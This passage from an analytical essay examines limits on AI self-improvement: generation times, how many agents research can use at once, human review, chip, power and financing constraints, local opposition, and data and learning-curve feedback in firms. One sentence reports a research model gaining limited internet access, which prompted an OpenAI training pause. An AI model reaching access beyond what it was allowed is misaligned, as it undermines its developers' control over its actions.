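| Year 5 | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| Year 6 | – | about 1 billion | 256 |

With a minimum of one month per doubling, growth becomes exponential at twelve doublings a year, which multiplies capability by 4,096 annually. With a six-month minimum, capability can only quadruple each year. Both minimums rule out a singularity, but they allow very different rates of growth.

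Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Generation times vary greatly between loops. Developing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades. Improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and improving a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can take seconds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives software the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because chipmakers must build new factories. The fastest loops cover only a small part of AI development. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes unless someone also improves the model inside it.

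Ord expects growth to settle into a faster exponential once automation has shortened the rounds as far as it can, because each round has a minimum generation time. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but growth can still be super-exponential if the factor rises from round to round. If each round took one month, the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 would reach 3.3 million in five months. If ideas become harder to find and the factor shrinks, growth is slower than exponential.

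Few people expected a real infinity, so the theorem is useful mainly for drawing attention to how short the rounds can become. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that progress could be dangerous even without accelerating. If automation made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each year would bring as much progress as ten years of research at the human pace.

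### How many researchers a problem can absorb

Companies could try to shorten the rounds by using more automated researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that research can use only so many of them at once. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing to what the first achieved.

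Jones's research equation allows for duplicated effort through the exponent λ, but it sets no limit on the pace of progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would still make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

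Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software for managing teams of AI agents is another. In Jones's equation, Trammell replaces the labour term L with the smaller of L and M, where M is the most labour that the current technology can use.

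What happens after automation depends on how quickly M grows. In an example with invented numbers, each doubling of the technology gives a company four times as much research labour but makes further percentage gains twice as hard to find. L and M start equal, and λ is 1.

| Labour the company can put to use after each doubling | Percentage growth rate after each doubling |
|---|---|
| 4 times as much | doubles |
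| 3 times as much | rises by half |
| 2 times as much | stays the same |
| No more than before | halves |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with research labour, growth accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than research labour but faster than the technology itself, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

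In this model, a software-only loop still needs an r above 1 to accelerate, but that is no longer enough. The historical estimates of r come from a period when, in Trammell's judgement, a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than any difficulty in using them all, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if researchers suddenly became plentiful.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. One is the serial depth of experiments, the number of calculations that have to be done one after another. A training run adjusts a model over and over, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but beyond some point they don't make a single experiment finish sooner.

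Faster chips shorten these serial steps, and better algorithms can too, as the NanoGPT contestants showed. A company could use such gains to shorten each round of development or to train a larger model, in which case the round might take as long as before.

The other reason is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Today's AI models are poor at finding different things to do because copies of a model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

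In other ways, AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, and it can read all the code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts that the switch from human to automated research could therefore greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can work together. But a population that grows quickly enough would eventually reach the new limit. Trammell also expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time. And the limit applies to the number of researchers, so smarter ones could speed up research even when adding more would not.

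### Larger and larger teams of agents

To find the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and the same amount of time. Because the time is fixed, researchers could separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

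Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, ran a similar experiment on building software. They gave groups of agents six hours to reproduce existing programs from scratch, without internet access. On the five hardest programs in a standard test, one agent passed 19% of the checks on average, 32 agents passed 27% and 128 agents passed 29%. They tested up to 1,024 agents on one of these programs, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

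Larger groups also worked faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the checks within about half an hour, while eight agents needed about an hour and a half. So 16 times as many agents were roughly three times as fast, and they used 64 hours of agent time instead of 12. If AI research behaved the same way, λ would be about 0.4, and a software-only loop would accelerate only if β were lower than that. This estimate is very rough, because reproducing a known program is probably easier to divide up than research, in which each result can change what is worth trying next.

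Evidence closer to AI research is more limited and less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares one agent with four parallel agents on four tasks. The extra agents helped on three tasks but not on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model.

Adding more independent agents brings diminishing returns. A company that runs many attempts and keeps the best is relying on luck, and the best score rises slowly with the number of attempts. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for chips and formal mathematical proofs. Twenty independent agents achieved between 60% and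 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

Agents can do better by cooperating, but they have to keep track of one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form almost 500,000. Fred Brooks's classic book *The Mythical Man-Month* explains why adding people can delay a software project. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that each agent became more efficient as groups first grew and less efficient once they grew large. Wang and colleagues tested very large teams on four tasks, and a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on those tasks.

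Better organisation can raise the limit, however. On the same four tasks, ten separate teams of ten scored 8–30% higher than one team of 100. Agents within each team shared their discoveries, and running ten teams gave the researchers ten chances at a good result. Coordination can also take little computing power. In the system described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinating agent accounts for about half a percent or less of the text processed, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the other agents' work is redundant.

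Cooperation can also save time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They estimate that these groups needed about a third of the time to match a single agent that produced the same amount of text, though they brought no improvement on coding tests. They also mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some hard problems can evidently occupy thousands of agents, but nobody has reported how far 1,000 would have got on this one.

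These results support Trammell's view that the limit exists and that technology can move it. None of them shows whether it would move quickly enough, because that would require repeating the same test over several years as models and coordination tools improve.

### The steps that people still do

Until AI can do all of the research, some steps also have to wait for people. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the effect of such holdups in the 1960s, when he considered how much faster a program runs if only part of it can use extra processors. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

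1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose that AI takes over 90% of the work on a project and people still do the other 10% at their old speed. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people did, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast, and if AI does it 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the other 10% would take as long as before, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same calculation to science. If AI could do 40% of scientific work 90 times as fast, science as a whole would speed up by only about 65%.

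The formula holds the human share fixed, but better AI will reduce it. As with the parts of a training run that AI cannot improve, each tenfold increase in the maximum speed-up requires cutting that share to a tenth. The last tasks left to humans therefore limit the speed-up far more than their original share of the work suggests.

For example, human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because there was much more code to check. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but people or software still have to check them. If engineers had spent 10% of their time on review in 2024, an invented figure, checking eight times as much code at the same speed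 would take 80% of their time, and checking ten times as much would take all of it.

Anthropic's automated reviewer reads every proposed code change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the tool on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but the tool would have missed the other two thirds. Claude also writes much of the new code, and a reviewer built on the same model could miss the same mistakes that Claude misses when writing it.

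Automated review doesn't have to be perfect to relieve the bottleneck. If it could reliably clear nine changes out of ten, people would have only a tenth as much to read. A company could also relieve the bottleneck by checking less, but it has no similar way around a shortage of chips. How much human review slows AI development therefore depends partly on how many undetected mistakes a company is willing to risk. Anthropic expects that if AI systems come to design their own successors, most of the work left for people will be overseeing and checking them.

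## Chips, electricity, money and public consent

A fixed stock of chips would limit automated research, but AI companies keep buying more. As they expand, they bid up the price of chips, buildings and electricity, and people who live near new data centres start to object.

### How buyers push up their own costs

The strength of this negative feedback depends on how far suppliers respond to higher prices. Let η be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%. If AI companies have a total budget B, the quantity Q that they can buy follows

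Q ∝ B^(η/(1+η))

If η is 1, ten times the budget buys 3.2 times as many chips, at 3.2 times the price per chip. If η is 4, it buys 6.3 times as many. If η is 0, it buys the same number of chips at ten times the price.

η is low over a few months because a new chip factory takes years to build. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. η is much higher over several years because suppliers have time to expand. A shortage that ends when a new factory opens only delays growth, but one that building cannot end, such as a lack of money in the economy as a whole, limits growth for much longer.

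### From order to delivery

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a company has to wait for more computing power. Larger orders take longer because they use up the spare capacity at one stage of the supply chain after another.

| What the company needs | Its investment in computing power | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
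| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| More equipment in existing chip factories | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Long waits also slow the next round of investment. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see how the products sell and then decide whether to continue. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

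Companies have found ways to shorten the waits. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Anthropic is using five sites at once, several of them from developers that already had land, permits and a power connection. Investors also waited less than the essay assumed, agreeing to pay for much of Anthropic's expansion before its revenue rose sharply.

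Electricity could hold growth back for longer. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, and the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Current trends in chip sales and energy efficiency imply that AI's demand for electricity grows by roughly 75% a year. At that rate, if AI uses 30 gigawatts now, it would need as much electricity as the whole world generates today, about 3,500 gigawatts on average, in a little over eight years.

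### How long spending can keep growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An older Epoch AI estimate put the growth of total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That period includes the rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

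The leading AI companies are growing faster than the industry. Anthropic's spending on computing power rises about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they already had 15–20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all the world's capacity in about three and a half years and could then grow only as fast as the industry.

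The industry's growth depends on what the world can spend. Its capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Chips are also getting better value, and Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by each dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If new capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, spending therefore has to grow by a factor of 3.3/1.49, or about 2.2. Assuming that world output grows by 3% a year, spending reaches a share s of it after

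ln(s/0.01) / ln(3.3/(1.49 × 1.03)) years

which is about three years if s is 10%. If chips did not get cheaper, it would take two, so cheaper chips delay the problem by only about a year. The table gives the results for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in new capacity | Yearly growth in spending | Years to 10% of world output | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, like Anthropic's spending | 2.7× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
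| 3.3× (doubling every seven months) | 2.2× | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.5× (doubling every nine months) | 1.7× | 4.7 | 9.4 |

Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, takes up about a quarter of world output, so spending 10% of output on AI alone would equal about 40% of all investment. The true dates may be somewhat earlier, because buildings and power equipment probably get cheaper more slowly than chips.

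The bottom row is close to what is happening now, since the biggest builders of data centres are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2026 becomes about $3 trillion in 2028 and $5 trillion in 2029, which would match the "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects.

The economist Basil Halperin calls the obstacle "running out of GDP", which is also the title of a paper of his that Cunningham and colleagues listed as forthcoming in September 2026. They summarise his worry as productivity perhaps growing too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Computing power would keep growing after spending reached the highest affordable share of world output. If spending then grew only as fast as world output while chips kept improving at their present rate, new capacity would still double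 about every 19 months. The limit on spending would also rise if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would matter. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

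growth of the horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the returns to research. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the contribution from larger training runs, and r represents the contribution from better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves both contributions, so the horizon grows half as fast.

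The equation requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with training compute in a fairly straight line, with similar slopes in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

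They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that can do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

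The model assumes that only computing power limits research, so it rules out a software-only acceleration. It also fits recent progress poorly. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's computing power and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate. Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the earlier pattern had held, OpenAI's computing power would have doubled about as often, but it grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. Something else must have sped progress up, so a shortage of chips might delay progress less than the forecast implies.

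### Who pays for the chips

Businesses usually spend their own cash first because it is their cheapest source of money, and turn to lenders and new shareholders when it runs short. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* dates this switch to 2026 for the largest data-centre builders. Each further expansion then becomes more expensive to finance.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do much of the building. Since 2023, their combined capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, and their cash from operations by about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake this cash around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends then continued, the companies would need outside money for 28% of their capital spending a year later and 48% after two years, even if they put all their operating cash into building.

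The financial strain varies by company. Oracle's spending already exceeds its operating cash, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment.

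Revenue from AI is growing quickly, but from a much lower level than capital spending. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion a year by July. The industry's capital spending is about ten times that. This comparison makes the finances look worse than they are, because the chips will earn money for several years and the leading AI developers use less than half of them. But AI companies depend heavily on outside investors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they lose money if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little.

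Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites nearly $50 billion that investors agreed to lend for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, including about $34.5 billion for chips. A separate company borrows the chip money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charge 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Part of the difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

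These loans show that a young company can borrow far more than it earns. They also concentrate risk, because a collapse in demand for AI could leave Anthropic unable to pay just as Broadcom's own business suffers.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and political obstacles to construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Another drop on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly below its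 level of 5 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026).

A fall in a company's share price leaves its existing cash and contracts in place. The lenders to Anthropic's chip project have agreed to pay in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, mostly by summer 2027. Much of the construction in 2027 will therefore follow decisions that companies made before the fall. New projects are more exposed. A company whose shares have lost a quarter of their value has to issue a third more of them to raise the same amount, and lenders may ask for higher interest. If prices recover within months, the main effect will probably be a delay. A lasting slowdown would be more likely if AI products earned too little to justify the next round of building.

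### Opposition, pauses and bans

Data centres compete with their neighbours for electricity and water, and some run polluting generators. As companies build more of them, more people notice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That total equals only about one month of the industry's worldwide capital spending, but it leaves out projects that developers delayed or never proposed.

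Opposition has since grown. On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A developer that loses a vote in one town can try another town or country, so a single defeat mostly means delay and extra expense. If most places with good power connections refused, the supply of sites would become less responsive to price, and η would stay low for years.

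AI companies can also slow the loop. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August 2026 in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses together lasted less than a month, and such pauses delay later progress by at most their own length.

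The rules that OpenAI introduced afterwards could matter more. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes keeping the company's most advanced training off the live internet and reviewing each model before staff may use it and again before release. If staff use each new model to build the next one, a month-long review before they can start adds a month to every generation. The review therefore sets a minimum generation time, which matters more as the other steps get faster. Safety rules could also prevent accidents that would lead to longer pauses.

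Governments could impose stricter limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development in the United States. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

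The effect of a narrower ban would depend on how it defined the term. The broadest definition would forbid much of what AI companies already do. Anthropic's definition requires full automation, so a company could comply by keeping a few people involved while most of the loop continued. A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to carry on. It would last only as long as politicians supported it, but a shortage of chip factories lasts until someone builds more.

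### How far chips are from physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts powered the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1,100 watts per chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, so each calculation takes about 10^−12 joules, almost 400 million times the minimum for erasing a single bit. But a calculation involves many bits. If each calculation erased a thousand bits, to take an illustrative figure, it would use about 400,000 times the minimum.

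Conventional silicon chips will probably stop improving well before they close that gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that such chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten, which implies that energy efficiency is rising by a little over 40% a year. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years, so money and electricity are likely to become a problem much sooner. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer that avoided erasing it could in principle use less energy, but nobody has yet built one that can compete with ordinary chips.

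## How self-reinforcing advantages have levelled off in firms

Shortages of chips, electricity or money slow a whole industry, but one firm could still pull away from its rivals if being ahead helped it improve faster. A firm with more customers collects more data, gains more experience and can hire more people, all of which can bring it more customers. Economists have measured such loops in web search, retail, chips and aircraft. Some have kept one firm in the lead for decades, but most weakened as the firm grew.

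### More users, more data, a better product

A search engine records which results people click on and uses the clicks to improve its rankings. Better rankings attract more users, who supply more clicks. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory in which this loop leads one firm to dominate the market. A small rival may have better technology, but it pays more for each improvement because it has less data. If the rival launched a better product, the leader could copy it quickly and cheaply. Investors expect this and don't fund the rival, so the leader also has less need to innovate.

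The theory depends on how much the extra data help. Statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving an error takes four times as much. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues looked for this pattern in Amazon's sales forecasts (*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, 2019). A retailer can gain data by selling more products or by selling each product for longer. Longer sales histories made the forecasts more accurate, while more products made almost no difference. That weakens the loop, because a large retailer can add products faster than a small one but can't build up sales history any faster.

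More data improves a search engine's results, but by less than a simple comparison of common and rare queries suggests. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, examined hundreds of billions of searches on two search engines and found that people clicked on results much more often after common queries than after rare ones. Common queries may just be easier to answer, so the researchers also followed thousands of new queries as they became popular. Over a query's first thousand clicks, the click-through rate rose by only about two percentage points, from 67% to 69% on one of the engines, and most of the gain came early.

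Klein and colleagues ran a cleaner test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm, using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past searches. People then rated the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz did much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data.

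A lack of data can be a serious obstacle for a very small firm. A "rare" query was one that appeared about once a week in Cliqz's records. Google has vastly more users and may see many of the same queries often. Cliqz closed soon after the experiment, and nobody knows whether more data would have made its results as good as Google's.

A larger rival has less to gain from more data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tracked almost 44,000 new queries on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each time the number of searches doubled, the results improved by about the same small amount. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

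They combined this with a field experiment on 2,354 American computer users to see whether better results would win customers. The researchers paid some participants to try Bing, and their software reversed the order of Bing's results for some of this group. These users noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only about three percentage points, and even that could have been due to chance. The strength of the data loop depends on the effect of data on quality multiplied by the effect of quality on market share, and both effects are small. In the researchers' simulations, the loop made changes in market share from other causes only about 1% larger. In the amplification series, g is therefore about 0.01, far below the value of 1 at which a gain would sustain itself.

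These simulations cover only Google and Bing on American desktop computers, and they extrapolate from new queries to much more common ones. Other evidence suggests that data matter more. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that Yahoo learned faster from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them, so studies that count only searches may understate the advantage of size. He et al. add that a search engine can learn about a rare query from related ones, and finds more of these links as its data grow. Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment in China in which a smaller search engine stopped using the market leader's data for some of its users, and the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

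### Why better predictions have a limit

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, explain how a data loop can speed up at first and still level off. In their model, firms use data to predict something uncertain, such as what customers will want. The quality of a firm's product falls with the square of its prediction error. In the simplest version, average quality is

Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

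Ā is the quality that perfect prediction would bring, and σ² is the effect of events that no data can predict. Ω measures the firm's stock of knowledge as the precision of its forecasts. More data can shrink the error, 1/Ω, towards zero but not below it. The table uses invented values of 10 for Ā and 1 for σ².

| Stock of knowledge (Ω) | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 |
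| 2 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 |
| unlimited | 9 |

Data also go out of date, and a large stock loses a larger share of its value than a small one. Suppose that customers' tastes drift enough each year to add 0.25 to the squared error. A firm with a stock of 1 starts the next year with 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, a loss of a fifth. A firm with a stock of 4 starts with 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2, a loss of half. As the stock grows, the yearly loss grows too, until new data only replace what the firm loses.

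A new firm's growth can follow an S-shaped curve. With little data, the firm makes a poor product, sells little of it and so gathers new data slowly. Once it has enough, its data, product quality and sales can all rise faster and faster until the limit on prediction slows them down. Under some conditions, this accelerating phase never occurs. A new firm may sell at a loss to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable.

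Their argument has an important exception. If a firm uses data for research, each discovery can permanently improve its product, and the next discovery adds to that improvement, so data can sustain growth indefinitely. But prediction can only get so accurate, which limits how much data can add to each round of research. In the simplest version, quality rises by at most a fixed amount per period. In a version where the gains multiply, it can grow exponentially. Data alone would not make the percentage growth rate rise forever in either version. An AI company could use its data for both prediction and research. Records of how programmers correct a coding assistant could help the assistant guess what they want, or help its developer train a better model.

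### Experience and forgetting

Manufacturers learn from making things as well as from studying their customers. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. If Q is the total number of units made so far, then

cost ∝ Q^−b

A 20% fall in cost for each doubling corresponds to a b of 0.32. That is close to the average that Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found for seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. A factory making a new chip may at first throw away 90% of its output because of defects, but with practice it can reduce this to less than 10%.

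Lower costs allow lower prices, which bring more sales and more experience. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how strongly customers respond to prices. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.8%. If 1% more cumulative output lowers costs by 0.32%, and prices fall in line with costs, the rate of sales rises by 0.32 × 1.8, or about 0.58%. This feedback exponent, p, is below 1, so the percentage growth of cumulative output slows. To keep that growth constant, a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by about 3.1%. This simple calculation leaves out other reasons for demand to grow, but it shows that the loop can be too weak to accelerate even when the learning curve is steep.

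Rivals also learn from a leader's production. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. But rivals together made many more chips than any one firm, so a typical firm gained more experience from their output than from its own. Engineers changing jobs and firms working together may spread this knowledge, although the study could not identify how it spread. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

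Suppose that one firm has made 30% of the world's chips and another has made 10%. If each chip made elsewhere adds 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, the leader's experience is 30 + 0.3 × 70, or 51, and the follower's is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37. With a b of 0.32, the leader's costs are only about 10% lower than the follower's. If firms learned nothing from one another, the leader's costs would be about 30% lower.

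Even this advantage rarely lasted beyond one generation of chips. Experience with the previous generation helped substantially in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven new firms entered and five left. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes a similar loss when firms move a new process away from where they developed it, because some of what the engineers learned applies only there. It also attributes the learning to deliberate efforts to reduce defects, not just to production volume.

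Firms can also lose the experience they have gained. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the hours of labour that went into each of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliners. The hours rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, whereas a standard learning curve predicts that they would have kept falling. Benkard estimated that the company's stock of experience shrank by about 4% a month, or 39% a year. Experience with the original plane also carried over only partly to a later, shorter version.

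Forgetting limits how much a firm can gain from experience. If a factory builds the same number of planes every month and loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month, that experience levels off at about 25 months' worth of output, because the factory then loses as much each month as it gains. Costs stop falling at that point, however many planes the company has built. An AI company can store a trained model indefinitely, so it should lose less knowledge than an aircraft factory whose workers leave.

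### How fast a firm can grow

A firm with better data and lower costs still has to expand to make use of them. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that the number of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow. Planning an expansion takes people who know the firm and have worked together. New hires need time to gain that experience, and the existing managers have to train them while running the business.

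Suppose managers can spend a fifth of their time on training, and training each newcomer takes half a year of an experienced manager's time. The firm can then add at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%, to its management each year. This percentage is the same however many managers the firm already has, so Penrose's argument limits the speed of growth but sets no maximum size. Once the newcomers have experience, they can train others. In the terms used earlier, p is at most 1, so a firm can grow exponentially for a long time, but its percentage growth rate can't keep rising. A company that runs largely on copies of one AI model would need less of this training, although its managers would still have to decide what the copies should do.

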